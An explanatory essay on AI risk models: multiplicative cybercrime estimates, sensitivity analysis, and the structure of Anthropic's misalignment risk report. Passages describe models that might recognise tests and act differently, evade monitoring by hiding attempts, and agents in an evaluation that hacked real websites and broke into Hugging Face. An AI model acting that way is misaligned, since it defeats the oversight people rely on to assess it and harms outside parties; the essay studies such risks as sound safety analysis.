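# Finding and reporting the unverified assumptions that drive AI risk estimates

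## Risk models and the numbers they are built from

A risk model is an explicit account of how a hazard leads to harm, how likely that harm is, and how large it would be. Nuclear engineers were building detailed risk models by the 1970s. AI companies and safety researchers now build them too, for example to cover criminals who use a chatbot to break into company networks, or an AI agent that sabotages the work of the company running it. Some of these models express the result as a number and others as a word. In both cases the result depends on the modellers' assumptions, and someone who sees only the result cannot tell which assumptions matter most or whether anybody has checked them.

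In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (an AI system acting on aims its developers did not intend) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Readers cannot tell from the rating alone how much those incidents influenced the estimate, or what else did.

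A risk estimate in dollars can look exact whatever assumptions it is built on. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research group SaferAI, presents nine models of AI-assisted cybercrime. One of them, for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms, estimates $102 million of damage a year before any help from AI. If the model had assumed ten times as many attackers, the estimate would have been about $1 billion.

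### From hazard to harm

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from the same group, sets out the group's method and vocabulary. A hazard is the source of a risk, which for AI is often a capability or tendency of the system. Harm is the bad outcome once it has happened, such as money lost or people hurt. A scenario is the sequence of causal steps that links the two. The group calculates risk by multiplying how often the sequence starts, how probable it is that the sequence runs to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. For deliberate misuse, they split the first term into the number of attackers and the number of attempts each one makes, because AI could change these for different reasons. For example, AI may draw in new criminals by making attacks easier, and it may help existing gangs work faster.

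The ransomware figure, for example, is the product of 10 criminal groups, 200 attempts per group per year, a 6.4% chance of success and about $0.8 million of damage per success.

An input, or parameter, is a quantity that the model needs but does not calculate. Which quantities are inputs depends on how far the modellers broke the estimate down. Murray and colleagues calculated the 6.4% above by multiplying the chances of eleven steps, from scanning the internet for vulnerable firms to encrypting their files, so it is not an input. They took two of the steps to be certain and gave the other nine chances between 50% and 90%. They also calculated the number of groups, 10, starting from about 700 ransomware "affiliates" (criminals who rent the software from a larger gang) and assuming that roughly 200 of these are groups of the right size. Of those 200, 40% go after firms of the right size,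 which leaves 80. Of those 80, 40% both steal data and encrypt it, which leaves 32, and 29% of those get in through a software flaw, which makes about 10.

A shorter model could have taken the 10 and the 6.4% directly as inputs, but critics would have had much less to examine. However, in the methodology paper, Murray and colleagues warn that when a model is split into narrow steps, the experts estimating them may each picture a different mechanism, so that the multiplied estimates describe no coherent attack.

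### A model small enough to follow by hand

Take a simplified model with the same four factors and invented round values:

yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

| Input | Median | Factor | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 100 | 2 | 50 to 200 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 5% | 1.5 | 3.3% to 7.5% |
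| Damage per success | $1 million | 10 | $100,000 to $10 million |

The true value is equally likely to be above or below the median. The 90% interval is the range that, in the modeller's judgement, has a 90% chance of containing the true value, with a 5% chance that it lies above the range and a 5% chance that it lies below. Here the interval runs from the median divided by the factor to the median times the factor. Multiplying the medians gives 1,000 attempts a year, 50 successes and $50 million of harm.

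These intervals describe uncertainty about a quantity, not how that quantity varies from one victim to the next. "Damage per success" is the average damage over all successful attacks, and the interval from $100,000 to $10 million means that this average is known only to within a factor of ten either way. A single attack could cost far more than $10 million. Murray and colleagues use their intervals in the same sense. They expect their method to underestimate the total risk where a few enormous losses dominate, and they recommend modelling such losses separately.

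The example also treats the four inputs as independent, so learning the true number of attackers would not change the modeller's estimate of the damage per success. This structural assumption is doubtful, since easy and lucrative attacks ought to attract more attackers. Each input is also assumed to be lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. A lognormal quantity can never be negative, and it is as likely to be more than ten times its median as less than a tenth of it. With median damage of $1 million, for example, damage above $10 million is as probable as damage below $100,000. The lognormal is only an approximation for the success chance, because it has no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 100%. With a median of 5% and a factor of 1.5, though, values near 100% practically never occur.

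The factor determines the width of the curve. In a normal distribution, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is σ = ln(factor) / 1.645. For damage, σ is ln(10) / 1.645, or 1.40.

The mean, or expected value, is the probability-weighted average of all possible values. For a lognormal quantity, the long upper tail always pulls the mean above the median, by a factor of e^(σ²/2). Damage per success has a median of $1 million and a mean of about $2.7 million. Both figures describe the same attacks, so a report that gives "the estimate" without saying whether it is the mean or the median leaves out important information.

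### Monte Carlo simulation

Multiplying the medians gives one number and no range. Multiplying the four upper ends gives $4.5 billion, which is far too high for the upper end of the result, because all four inputs would have to lie near the top of their ranges at once.

Monte Carlo simulation estimates the range by repeating the calculation many times. In each round, a computer draws one random value from each input's distribution, multiplies the values and records the answer. One round might draw 130 attackers, 6 attempts each, a 4% chance and $3 million of damage, which makes $94 million. The next might draw 80, 22, 5.5% and $300,000, which makes $29 million. After 100,000 rounds, the computer sorts the answers. The middle one approximates the median, the 5,000th and 95,000th mark the ends of the 90% interval, and their overall average is the mean.

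For this example the simulation would give a median of $50 million, a 90% interval from about $3.4 million to $725 million and a mean of about $188 million. Lognormal inputs also allow a check with a pocket calculator, since the logarithm of a product is a sum and the variances of independent terms add. The factor K for the result follows from the four input factors:

ln K = √[(ln 2)² + (ln 3)² + (ln 1.5)² + (ln 10)²] ≈ 2.675, so K ≈ 14.5

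The interval runs from about $3.4 million to $725 million, which is $50 million divided and multiplied by 14.5. Most of its width comes from the damage input. The mean uses the same multiplier formula as before, with σ now 1.63.

Real models rarely allow this shortcut. Murray and colleagues fitted distributions with fixed upper and lower bounds to most likely values and ranges, so they needed the simulation. In each round they took all the values from a single expert, so that an expert's tendency to guess high affected every value in that round. For ransomware with the AI systems of late 2025, the experts were language models prompted to answer as five different security specialists. The 100,000 rounds gave $8.8 million at the 5th percentile, a most likely value of about $103 million, and $1.75 billion at the 95th percentile, about 200 times the 5th. For the same scenario, the human experts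 had predicted much larger increases in harm from AI, in some cases more than ten times larger.

The $103 million and the $102 million quoted earlier are different quantities, so neither confirms the other. The $102 million is the product of single best guesses for a world without AI assistance, and the $103 million is the peak of a simulated distribution for a world with it. Their closeness is not evidence about the effect of AI, because multiplying most likely values does not in general give the most likely value of the product, let alone its mean.

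### Models that consist of arguments

Many AI risk models contain no multiplication. Paté-Cornell (2025) observes in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a qualitative assessment usually describes the risk with adjectives such as "small", while a quantitative one produces a distribution of possible losses. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, give Britain's National Risk Register as an example of an approach in between. It scores threats from pandemics to cyberattacks by likelihood and impact and places them on a grid.

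The argued models that matter most for AI are safety cases and company risk reports. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Company risk reports are structured similarly. The sabotage section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the threat and then defends a series of claims. The first concerns what to expect before examining the new model, given experience with earlier models, the incentives in training and the difficulty of producing a model that is coherently or subtly misaligned. The second rests on the company's tests of the model's alignment. An earlier trial of the format, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible".

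In such a report, premises take the place of a numerical model's inputs, but no arithmetic connects them to the conclusion. A reader who doubts the 5% in the example above can put in 10% and calculate the new harm, but no formula shows whether doubt that training incentives favour well-behaved models should change "very low" to "low" or "high", or leave it unchanged. Outsiders can still judge whether the premises are strong enough. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and the companies' claims about them, did so for another part of the February report, where Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. In METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the reviewers, who had also seen non-public material, did not think that the report adequately supported this conclusion. The risk might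 still be very low even if the report did not adequately support that claim.

Researchers disagree about whether numbers improve risk analysis. Paté-Cornell objects that qualitative analysis often mixes facts with the analyst's preferences and generally ignores how one failure raises the chance of another. Murray and colleagues add that later statistics can contradict a prediction of ten times more damage, whereas a prediction of "significantly" more is hard to prove wrong. Touzet and colleagues favour quantification but grant that it is not always feasible or appropriate. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a precise probability may reflect no more knowledge than a qualitative description. Touzet and colleagues also hold that a safety case cannot replace a risk model, because its writers do not set out to map every route to harm or to estimate how likely and how severe each one is.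 They propose using risk models as evidence inside safety cases.

That arrangement would still rely on assumptions. For example, 29% of groups enter through a software flaw, but the modellers had to argue in words that this figure applies to these particular groups.

### Who uses the estimates

Developers use risk estimates to decide whether to release a model and which safeguards to add first. Regulators can compare the estimates with a limit. Murray and colleagues point to aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Touzet and colleagues describe one arrangement in which developers would do the modelling, independent experts would audit it, and regulators would compare the results with thresholds fixed in advance.

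The result of such a comparison can depend on whether it uses the median or the mean. Suppose a regulator set a limit of $100 million a year for the harm in the small example. The median of $50 million would pass and the mean of $188 million would fail, while the simulated chance of exceeding the limit would be about one in three. An insurer covering all these losses would need the mean, since premiums based on the median would fall far short of the average payout. It would also need the upper tail to know how much money to hold in reserve. Paté-Cornell notes that the mean cannot guide a risk-averse decision-maker who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

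The public usually gets a single adjective or figure describing the risk, and has to decide from that how much to accept and how far to trust the company or agency that published it.

For now, Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. They published them anyway because specific values let experts pinpoint where they disagree. A cybersecurity specialist who finds the $102 million figure absurd can say whether they object to the 200 attempts, the 50% chance of getting malicious code to run, or the assumption that an attack must succeed at every step.

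## Assumptions about numbers, structure and scope

A better number would satisfy a specialist who rejects the figure of 200 attempts. It would not satisfy one who rejects the rule that an attack must succeed at every step, because that objection is to the form of the calculation. Someone else might accept both assumptions and still object that Murray and colleagues count only economic damage while acknowledging that attacks on critical infrastructure can kill people.

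An assumption is anything that a model takes as given, and these objections correspond to three kinds of assumption. A numerical assumption is a value assigned to a quantity. A structural assumption is a choice about which factors the model contains, how they combine, and whether they vary independently. An assumption of scope is a decision to leave something out, such as certain threats, kinds of harm or AI systems. In the small example with 100 attackers, the 5% chance of success is a numerical assumption, treating four inputs as independent and multiplying them is a structural one, and counting only the dollar losses from one type of attack is an assumption of scope.

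### Borderline cases

Some values that look like estimates reflect choices about a model's structure. In some of their models, Murray and colleagues give reconnaissance, the attacker's search for targets and weak points, a 100% chance of success. A critic who knows that such searches often fail might lower this to 80%. But where the modellers count an attempt only after the attacker has finished reconnaissance, failed searches already reduce the number of attempts, so using 80% would count those failures twice.

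Independence is a structural choice that a modeller can, with some work, turn into a number. Sensitivity analysis, the study of how a model's output responds to changes, usually moves one input at a time across its interval. In the small example, doubling the attackers from 100 to 200 doubles the harm. The assumption that attackers and damage are independent has no row in the table of inputs and therefore no interval. This procedure never tests it, however wide the other intervals are.

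To test independence, the modeller has to add a correlation, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, with zero here meaning independence. Suppose that easy and lucrative attacks attract more criminals, so that the logarithms of attackers and damage have a correlation of 0.5. All four inputs keep the same medians and intervals, and the median harm stays at $50 million, but the mean rises from $188 million to about $252 million. With a correlation of 1, the mean reaches about $338 million. A modeller who reported only the median would see no effect. The test also covers only the alternative that somebody thought to specify.

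Leaving something out of a sum has the same effect as entering zero for it, so an assumption about scope could be seen as a numerical one. But nobody estimated the zero, and it doesn't appear in a table where a reader could question it.

### Five steps at 50%

Suppose an attack has five steps and each works against half of all firms. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five work against a randomly chosen firm is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

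Now suppose that half of the firms are careless about everything, and each step works against them 80% of the time. The other half are careful about everything, and each step works against them 20% of the time. Averaged over all firms, every step still has a 50% chance. But the whole attack succeeds against about 33% of the careless firms and almost none of the careful ones, or about 16% overall. In the extreme case, every step works against the careless firms and none works against the careful ones, so half of all attacks succeed.

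| How the five steps are related | Chance of each step | Chance of the whole attack |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 50% | 3% |
| 80% against careless firms, 20% against careful ones | 50% | 16% |
| All succeed or all fail together | 50% | 50% |

A sensitivity analysis that varied the probability of one step at a time would miss the effect of assuming independence. Even if one step always worked, the estimate would rise only from 3% to 6%. An analyst could conclude that no single assumption changes the estimate by more than a factor of two, when assuming independence could change it by a factor of sixteen.

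Multiplication would still give the right answer if each estimate were conditional, giving the chance that a step works once all the earlier ones have worked. An attacker who has got through the first step is probably inside a careless firm, so the later steps are more likely to work. In the mixed case the conditional chances are 50%, 68%, 76%, 79% and 80%, and their product is 16%. The result therefore depends on whether the expert estimated how often a step works overall or how often it works for attackers who have come this far, which can be very different.

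The least likely of the nine uncertain steps in the ransomware model has a 50% chance of success. If the nine estimates describe average firms, and the steps succeed or fail together as far as those numbers allow, the overall chance of success could be as high as 50% instead of 6.4%. That is an upper limit, not a likely value, and it would not apply if the experts estimated each step's chance given that the earlier steps had succeeded.

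### Steps that only succeed or fail

Murray and colleagues take their attack steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that groups it into 14 aims, or tactics, such as getting in, moving between machines and stealing data. For each relevant tactic, they ask experts for a single probability of success, covering every time the attacker uses it. They acknowledge that a single estimate leaves out differences between those attempts. For example, once attackers have found a way to move from one machine to the next, the same method may work again, so the second move may be more likely to succeed than the first.

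Each tactic in the model either succeeds or fails, and the attack succeeds only if every tactic does. Murray and colleagues call this a "first-order approximation". If a gang copies half of a firm's files, the model has to count the theft as a success or a failure, though half may be enough for extortion. The model also leaves out tactics that help an attack but aren't essential to it.

When the modellers divide a tactic into techniques, they also choose a rule for combining them. The attacker may need every technique to work, may try them all and need only one to work, or may get to try just one. If two independent techniques work 50% and 30% of the time, the attacker's chance of success is 15% when both must work, 65% when either is enough and the attacker can try both, and 50% or 30%, depending on the pick, when the attacker can try only one.

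The modellers considered an attack tree, which maps the possible routes through a particular network, but chose a simple chain instead. A tree for one typical network would not show how AI's help might differ against other networks, data on specific set-ups is sparse, and a full tree might need an impossible number of expert estimates. A simple chain also lowers the risk of overfitting, which means building in details that the data cannot support. These are good reasons for choosing the chain, but they are not evidence that its answer is close to the one a fuller model would give.

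These models have no separate term for defenders. Murray and colleagues use the type of target to infer how well it defends itself, and they describe their mapping from AI capabilities to risk as static. If a software company used AI to repair flaws as fast as criminals used it to find them, the model could reflect this only if an expert had allowed for it when estimating one of the four factors. Adding a fifth factor for the speed of repair would change the model's structure and probably lower the estimated effect of AI.

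Another assumption in the models, that every attacker has complete access to an AI system's dangerous capabilities, pushes the estimate up. The justification is that criminals can get around the safeguards of closed AI models or modify open ones. The true increase would be smaller if some criminals used AI badly or not at all.

The link between AI capability and each factor is also a structural choice. Murray and colleagues infer AI's effect from Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, or BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. They use these benchmarks even to estimate AI's effect on deceiving people, which neither one tests, and they list this as a limitation. An expert can put a wide interval around the effect of a given score on phishing, but the interval still assumes that the two are connected.

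### Anthropic's model of misalignment

The August 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic raised its misalignment rating, also contains a structured model, though it involves no multiplication. The report covers Mythos 5 and an internal system called Model 2, as they stood on 15 July. Anthropic defines misalignment as a property of a particular computation, whether or not anyone can observe it. A computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave).

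The quantity at issue is the expected catastrophic harm from such computations that Anthropic's safeguards would fail to prevent. The company divides it as follows:

total harm = harm through covered pathways + harm through uncovered pathways + harm from engineered misalignment

The covered pathways are eight routes to catastrophe that Anthropic lists, such as interfering with safety research or undermining decisions in major governments. The first two terms concern misalignment that arises by itself in training, while engineered misalignment is introduced on purpose by a person or an AI system.

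The covered term then splits into three:

covered harm = harm from known misalignment + harm from unknown pervasive misalignment + harm from unknown context-dependent misalignment

Misalignment is known if Anthropic has reason to think that it probably exists, in that form and to that degree. Pervasive misalignment appears over a broad range of inputs, so the company would expect to meet it in training or testing. Context-dependent misalignment appears only under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. The two unknown terms cover only severe misalignment, the kind that could contribute to one of the listed pathways. For each of the three, Anthropic uses the same product:

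harm = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × fraction of that harm left unmitigated

It then argues for ratings in a series of numbered claims.

| Misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Fraction unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, because Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
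| Unknown, context-dependent | Low for probability and harm together (Claim 4) | | Low (Claim 5) |

Anthropic first issued its safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). On the policy's web page, it promises Risk Reports that "quantify risk". But the quantities in this model are words such as "high" and "low", and Anthropic gives no rule for multiplying them.

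In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the document, the blogger thezvi calls the splits accounting identities, meaning they are true by definition. Every unknown misalignment is either pervasive or context-dependent. The division may still be unhelpful, and thezvi doubts that context-dependent misalignment is much less dangerous than the pervasive kind.

The structure does constrain the result in one way, because a sum of harms cannot be smaller than its largest part. In Claim 8, Anthropic rates the risk from engineered misalignment "low", so the total cannot be "very low", however low the other risks are. As thezvi points out, this is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its arguments probably still support "very low", and that it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Anthropic could reply that each rating covers a range, but then readers would need to know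 the ranges.

### One claim beneath many ratings

Claim 1 does not appear in the formula. In Claim 1, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to intentionally undermine the oversight that the company relies on to assess and restrain them. Claim 1 is a shared assumption, meaning one that several terms or claims of a risk model depend on.

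According to thezvi, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Claim 3 depends on Claim 1 because Anthropic's main evidence against pervasive misalignment is that it has not seen any in earlier, similar models. Anthropic uses the same reasoning for Claim 4, with less confidence. Claim 2 also depends on Claim 1, since Anthropic judges the known misbehaviour tolerable partly because it has found no sign of anything worse behind it. In Claim 5, Anthropic expects to notice harmful behaviour in time to stop it.

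Invented numbers can illustrate the effect on an estimate. Suppose that unknown pervasive misalignment has a 1% probability, that it would cause 100 units of harm, and that 30% of the harm would go unmitigated. The expected harm is 0.3 units. If Claim 1 were false, the absence of warning signs would be weaker evidence against misalignment and safeguards would stop less harm, so suppose that the probability rose to 10% and the unmitigated fraction to 90%. Changing only the probability would give 3 units, and changing only the unmitigated fraction would give 0.9. Changing both gives 9 units, 30 times the original figure. With a 5% chance that Claim 1 was false, the expected harm would be about 0.74 units, and about 60% of it would come from the possibility that the claim was false. A table that gave each rating its own uncertainty would not show this, because the errors would be treated as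 separate.

The value of "we saw no evidence" depends on how likely the evidence was to appear if a fault existed. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a severe hidden fault. If monitoring would reveal such a fault 90% of the time, a clean record lowers the chance to about 0.5%. If a faulty model could usually defeat the monitoring, so that it revealed the fault only 10% of the time, a clean record would lower the chance to about 4.5%. If a faulty model could always defeat the monitoring, the chance would stay at 5%, no matter how many records the company examined.

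Anthropic's direct evidence for Claim 1 comes from tests in which its models did poorly at concealing their reasoning and actions. The blogger thezvi thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that a model with strong covert capabilities might also recognise a test and behave differently in it. To that extent, the evidence for Claim 1 relies on Claim 1 being true, though thezvi grants that some of Anthropic's other evidence reduces this concern. The idea predates the August report, as Anthropic had already argued for a separate claim, "Inability to undermine the alignment assessment", in its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6.

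Independence also matters in Claim 5, where Anthropic argues that, for most reversible harm from internal use, a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, many of these would be monitored, and the company would catch at least one and respond. With five independent attempts and a 50% chance of catching each, the chance of catching at least one is 97%. If a single weakness either exposed all five or hid all five, the chance would be 50%. Claim 1 is one reason to expect the 97%, because a model with strong covert capabilities could hide every attempt in the same way.

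Monitoring can also fail without any action by the model, which Claim 1 does not cover. In one evaluation, thezvi notes, Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and three incidents involved the hacking of real websites. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review begun after the events at OpenAI. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company also ran 133 million conversations with contractors over eleven months without its biological-weapons filters. The commentary *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026) adds that the filter's record-keeping was off as well as its blocking, so staff had no flagged conversations to review. They would also have had none if the filter had been working and nobody had asked anything dangerous. Anthropic later scanned the stored conversations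 with a newer model, checked 62 high-risk ones by hand, and found none that gave an attacker usable help. Unlike the earlier lack of flags, that check is evidence of little harm.

Outsiders can look for shared assumptions before judging individual claims. When METR reviewed the 2025 pilot report, it asked Anthropic to confirm certain assumptions it expected to be "load-bearing".

### What the list of pathways leaves out

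Anthropic's formula has a separate term for harm through pathways outside the eight it analyses, which is better than leaving that harm out. The only support for a low value of this term is Claim 7, that the company's threat modelling is sufficient. Anthropic's argument for this claim is largely that it has thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could find. This assumption about scope has no natural range, so an analyst can't test it by doubling it, as they could with a probability.

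Anthropic's lists of risk pathways have varied in length. The pilot report had nine "representative pathways", according to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025). The *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Claude Mythos Preview gave six pathways their own headings and put the rest under "Other pathways". Four months later, Anthropic had eight. The differences may come from better thinking or different ways of grouping the same threats, but they show that the number of pathways is a choice.

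Thezvi rejects Claim 7 and compares the list of eight pathways to test questions that a student has seen in advance. The student's answers are poor evidence of how they would do on other questions. Similarly, Anthropic has prepared for these eight pathways in particular, so its defences against them are poor evidence of how it would cope with a ninth. A fair test would use only pathways that Anthropic had not used to plan its defences.

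The list also affects Claims 3, 4 and 7. "Severe" misalignment is defined as misalignment that could contribute to a listed pathway, so Claims 3 and 4 do not cover misalignment that could cause harm only in some other way, and only Claim 7 accounts for that risk.

Some exclusions are deliberate. Anthropic's pilot (2025) left out threats in which people's intention to do harm is central. Anthropic described its February 2026 report as covering "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". The August misalignment model excludes careless code and honest mistakes. Thezvi objects that most of the damage in the OpenAI incident of July 2026, when agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, was incidental to what the agents were trying to do. The damage included accidental corruption of OpenAI's training process. A model built around intentional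 harm could miss most of the damage in such an event.

The August report has no chapter or rating for offensive hacking, although ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) observes that cybersecurity drove much of what changed in that report. Outsiders cannot learn from it how likely Claude is to help criminals break into companies.

Anthropic unknowingly left the contractor conversations out of its February assessment, which therefore counted any risk from them as zero. In August the company changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low". Testing the assumptions stated in the February report could not have revealed the omission.

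Murray and colleagues also had to limit their scope, because they could not model every combination of attacker, target and method in detail. They favoured attacks that have been common in the past, dropped unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Favouring common attacks makes the scenarios less likely to include new kinds of attack that AI might make possible. They found that current AI raised the risk in seven of nine scenarios, but this should be read knowing that they had picked all nine expecting it to.

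## Measuring how much one input matters

Sensitivity analysis can find the dominant assumptions among those the modeller varies, but it cannot rank a threat that the model omits. An assumption is dominant if its plausible alternatives change the estimate, or the decision based on it, more than the alternatives to other assumptions do. Usually only a few assumptions are dominant, a rule of thumb that Razavi, Jakeman and colleagues (2021) call the "sparsity of factors" principle in *The future of sensitivity analysis*. They also complain that analysts tend to start from a method rather than a purpose. The choice of method matters because the measures below give quite different numbers for the same model.

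### Proportional response

The simplest measure is elasticity, which is the percentage change in the output when one input rises by 1%:

elasticity of input i = (∂Y/∂xᵢ) × (xᵢ / Y)

Y is the output, xᵢ is the value of the input, and ∂Y/∂xᵢ is the rate at which the output changes when only that input changes. In the small example, the rate of change with respect to attackers is the product of the other three factors. Multiplying it by the number of attackers and dividing by the harm gives 1, and the same calculation gives 1 for each of the other inputs. A 10% increase in any one input, such as the number of attackers, therefore increases harm by 10%.

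An input's elasticity depends on how many times it enters the model and how much of the total it affects. If a modeller used one guess of 50% for all five steps of an attack, the chance of success would be that guess to the fifth power, and its elasticity with respect to the guess would be 5. Raising the guess from 50% to 55% would raise the chance of success by 61%. If the model also counted $150 million of harm from an unrelated crime, the elasticity of total harm with respect to the number of attackers would fall to 0.25.

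Elasticity leaves out how uncertain each input is. The modeller knows the chance of success to within a factor of 1.5 and the damage only to within a factor of 10, yet both have an elasticity of 1. It is also calculated at one point, so in a model with curves or thresholds it can be quite different at nearby input values.

### One input at a time

One-at-a-time analysis takes the ranges into account. The analyst sets every input to its central value, moves one of them to the bottom and then the top of its range, records the output, puts the input back and goes on to the next. For the small example, where the central estimate is $50 million, this gives:

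| Input moved | Harm at the low end | Harm at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | $5 million | $500 million |
| Attempts per attacker | $17 million | $150 million |
| Attackers | $25 million | $100 million |
| Chance of success | $33 million | $75 million |

A tornado chart shows these results as horizontal bars with the longest at the top, which gives it the funnel shape it is named for. It is easy to read, and here it puts the inputs in the right order.

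However, each bar varies one input while holding the other three at their medians. The longest bar ends at $500 million, but the simulated 90% interval for the harm runs up to $725 million, and there is about an 8% chance that the harm exceeds $500 million. Adding the bars together also understates the harm when two inputs rise at once. Tripling the attempts adds $100 million to the $50 million baseline and raising the damage tenfold adds $450 million, for a total of $600 million, but the model gives $1.5 billion when both change. The two inputs interact, meaning that the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other.

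With stronger interactions, one-at-a-time analysis can miss the important inputs altogether. Suppose an attack costs a firm $1 million if either its backups or its intrusion alarm works, and $100 million if both fail. An analyst who starts with both working and switches off only the backups, or only the alarm, finds no change in the cost. Both bars have zero length, although these two defences decide whether the loss is $1 million or $100 million. UABDivulga's *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016) gives the similar case of a chemical reaction that explodes only for a particular combination of inputs.

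*How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (Saltelli and Annoni, 2010) makes the general case with geometry. If the range of each input is rescaled to length 1, the possible combinations of three inputs fill a cube. One-at-a-time analysis starts at the centre and moves half a unit along each axis, so it reaches the middle of each face but never a corner. All of its points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which fills about half of the cube's volume. The share is 31% for four inputs, as in the small example, and 0.25% for ten. Even within the sphere, the analysis tests only points along the axes.

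The percentages can overstate the problem because they measure volume rather than probability, and when the inputs follow bell curves the far corners are unlikely. An unexplored corner also doesn't matter if the analyst already knows how the model behaves there. In the small example, the inputs don't interact on a logarithmic scale, so the bars contain everything needed for a full analysis. Saltelli and Annoni's criticism applies when nobody has established that the model is additive on some scale. Models with thresholds or alternative routes to harm usually aren't additive on any scale.

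Changing only one input at a time is common. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42% failed to explore the space of inputs properly. An article in UABDivulga, also by Andrea Saltelli, puts the failure rate at 96% in 2014, so the rate evidently depends heavily on which papers are counted. The review's 2017 preprint gives several reasons for the practice. When only one input changes, the modeller knows what caused the change in the result. Models are more likely to crash when many inputs change at once. Letting everything vary may also produce an embarrassingly wide result, such as a cost-benefit study that runs from large losses to large gains.

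### Shares of the variance

Global methods vary all the inputs together and then work out how much each contributed to the spread of the output. The most common ones divide up the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The first-order Sobol index of an input, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when input i has a particular value and all the others vary. An analyst can estimate the index for damage from existing simulation results. The analyst sorts the 100,000 rounds by damage, divides them into 100 groups, and averages the harm within each group. The variance of those 100 averages, divided by the variance of harm across all the rounds, is approximately the index. If the inputs are independent, the index is also the average fraction by which learning the input's true value would reduce the variance.

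The small example needs no simulation on the logarithmic scale. Each input's share is the squared logarithm of its factor divided by the sum of these squares, 7.15.

| Input | (ln factor)² | Share of variance | Factor for the harm once this input is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage per success | 5.30 | 74% | 3.9 |
| Attempts per attacker | 1.21 | 17% | 11.5 |
| Attackers | 0.48 | 7% | 13.2 |
| Chance of success | 0.16 | 2% | 14.1 |

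With all four inputs uncertain, the factor is 14.5. If research established that the damage is $1 million per success, the interval would narrow to between about $13 million and $195 million. Knowing the chance of success exactly would barely narrow the original interval. The four inputs have identical elasticities, so their shares vary from 2% to 74% only because their ranges differ.

The same formula gives different shares when applied to the harm in dollars, because the inputs interact on that scale. Damage alone accounts for 47% of the variance, attempts for 4%, attackers for 1.5% and the chance of success for 0.5%. These add up to 53%. The other 47% comes from several inputs being high at once, and first-order indices don't assign it to any input.

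The total index counts an input's interactions as well:

S_Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y)

An input's total share is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if we learned every input except that one. In dollars, the total shares are 92% for damage, 39% for attempts, 18% for attackers and 6% for the chance of success. They add up to 155% because each interaction counts once for every input involved. *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects* (2020) gives the general rule that, for independent inputs, first-order shares add up to at most the whole variance and total shares to at least the whole.

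The firm with two defences shows why both indices are useful. Suppose each defence fails 10% of the time, independently of the other. Each then has a first-order index of 9%, which might lead an analyst to dismiss both, but a total index of 91%. A large gap between the two indices means that the input matters mainly in combination with others. If an input's total index is near zero, the modeller can fix that input at any reasonable value.

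Whether to use dollars or logarithms depends on the question. Logarithms suit someone who wants to know whether the harm is nearer $10 million or $1 billion, and dollars suit someone who pays the losses. In dollars, a few enormous outcomes supply most of the variance. Damage ranks first on both scales here, but in other models the ranking can change with the scale, because Sobol indices generally depend on it, as *The f-Sensitivity Index* (2015) notes. The shares also depend on the input ranges, which may be guesses. According to *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018), the indices may not be robust to errors in the assumed distributions, even when the relative importance of the inputs is robust.

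### Borgonovo's delta

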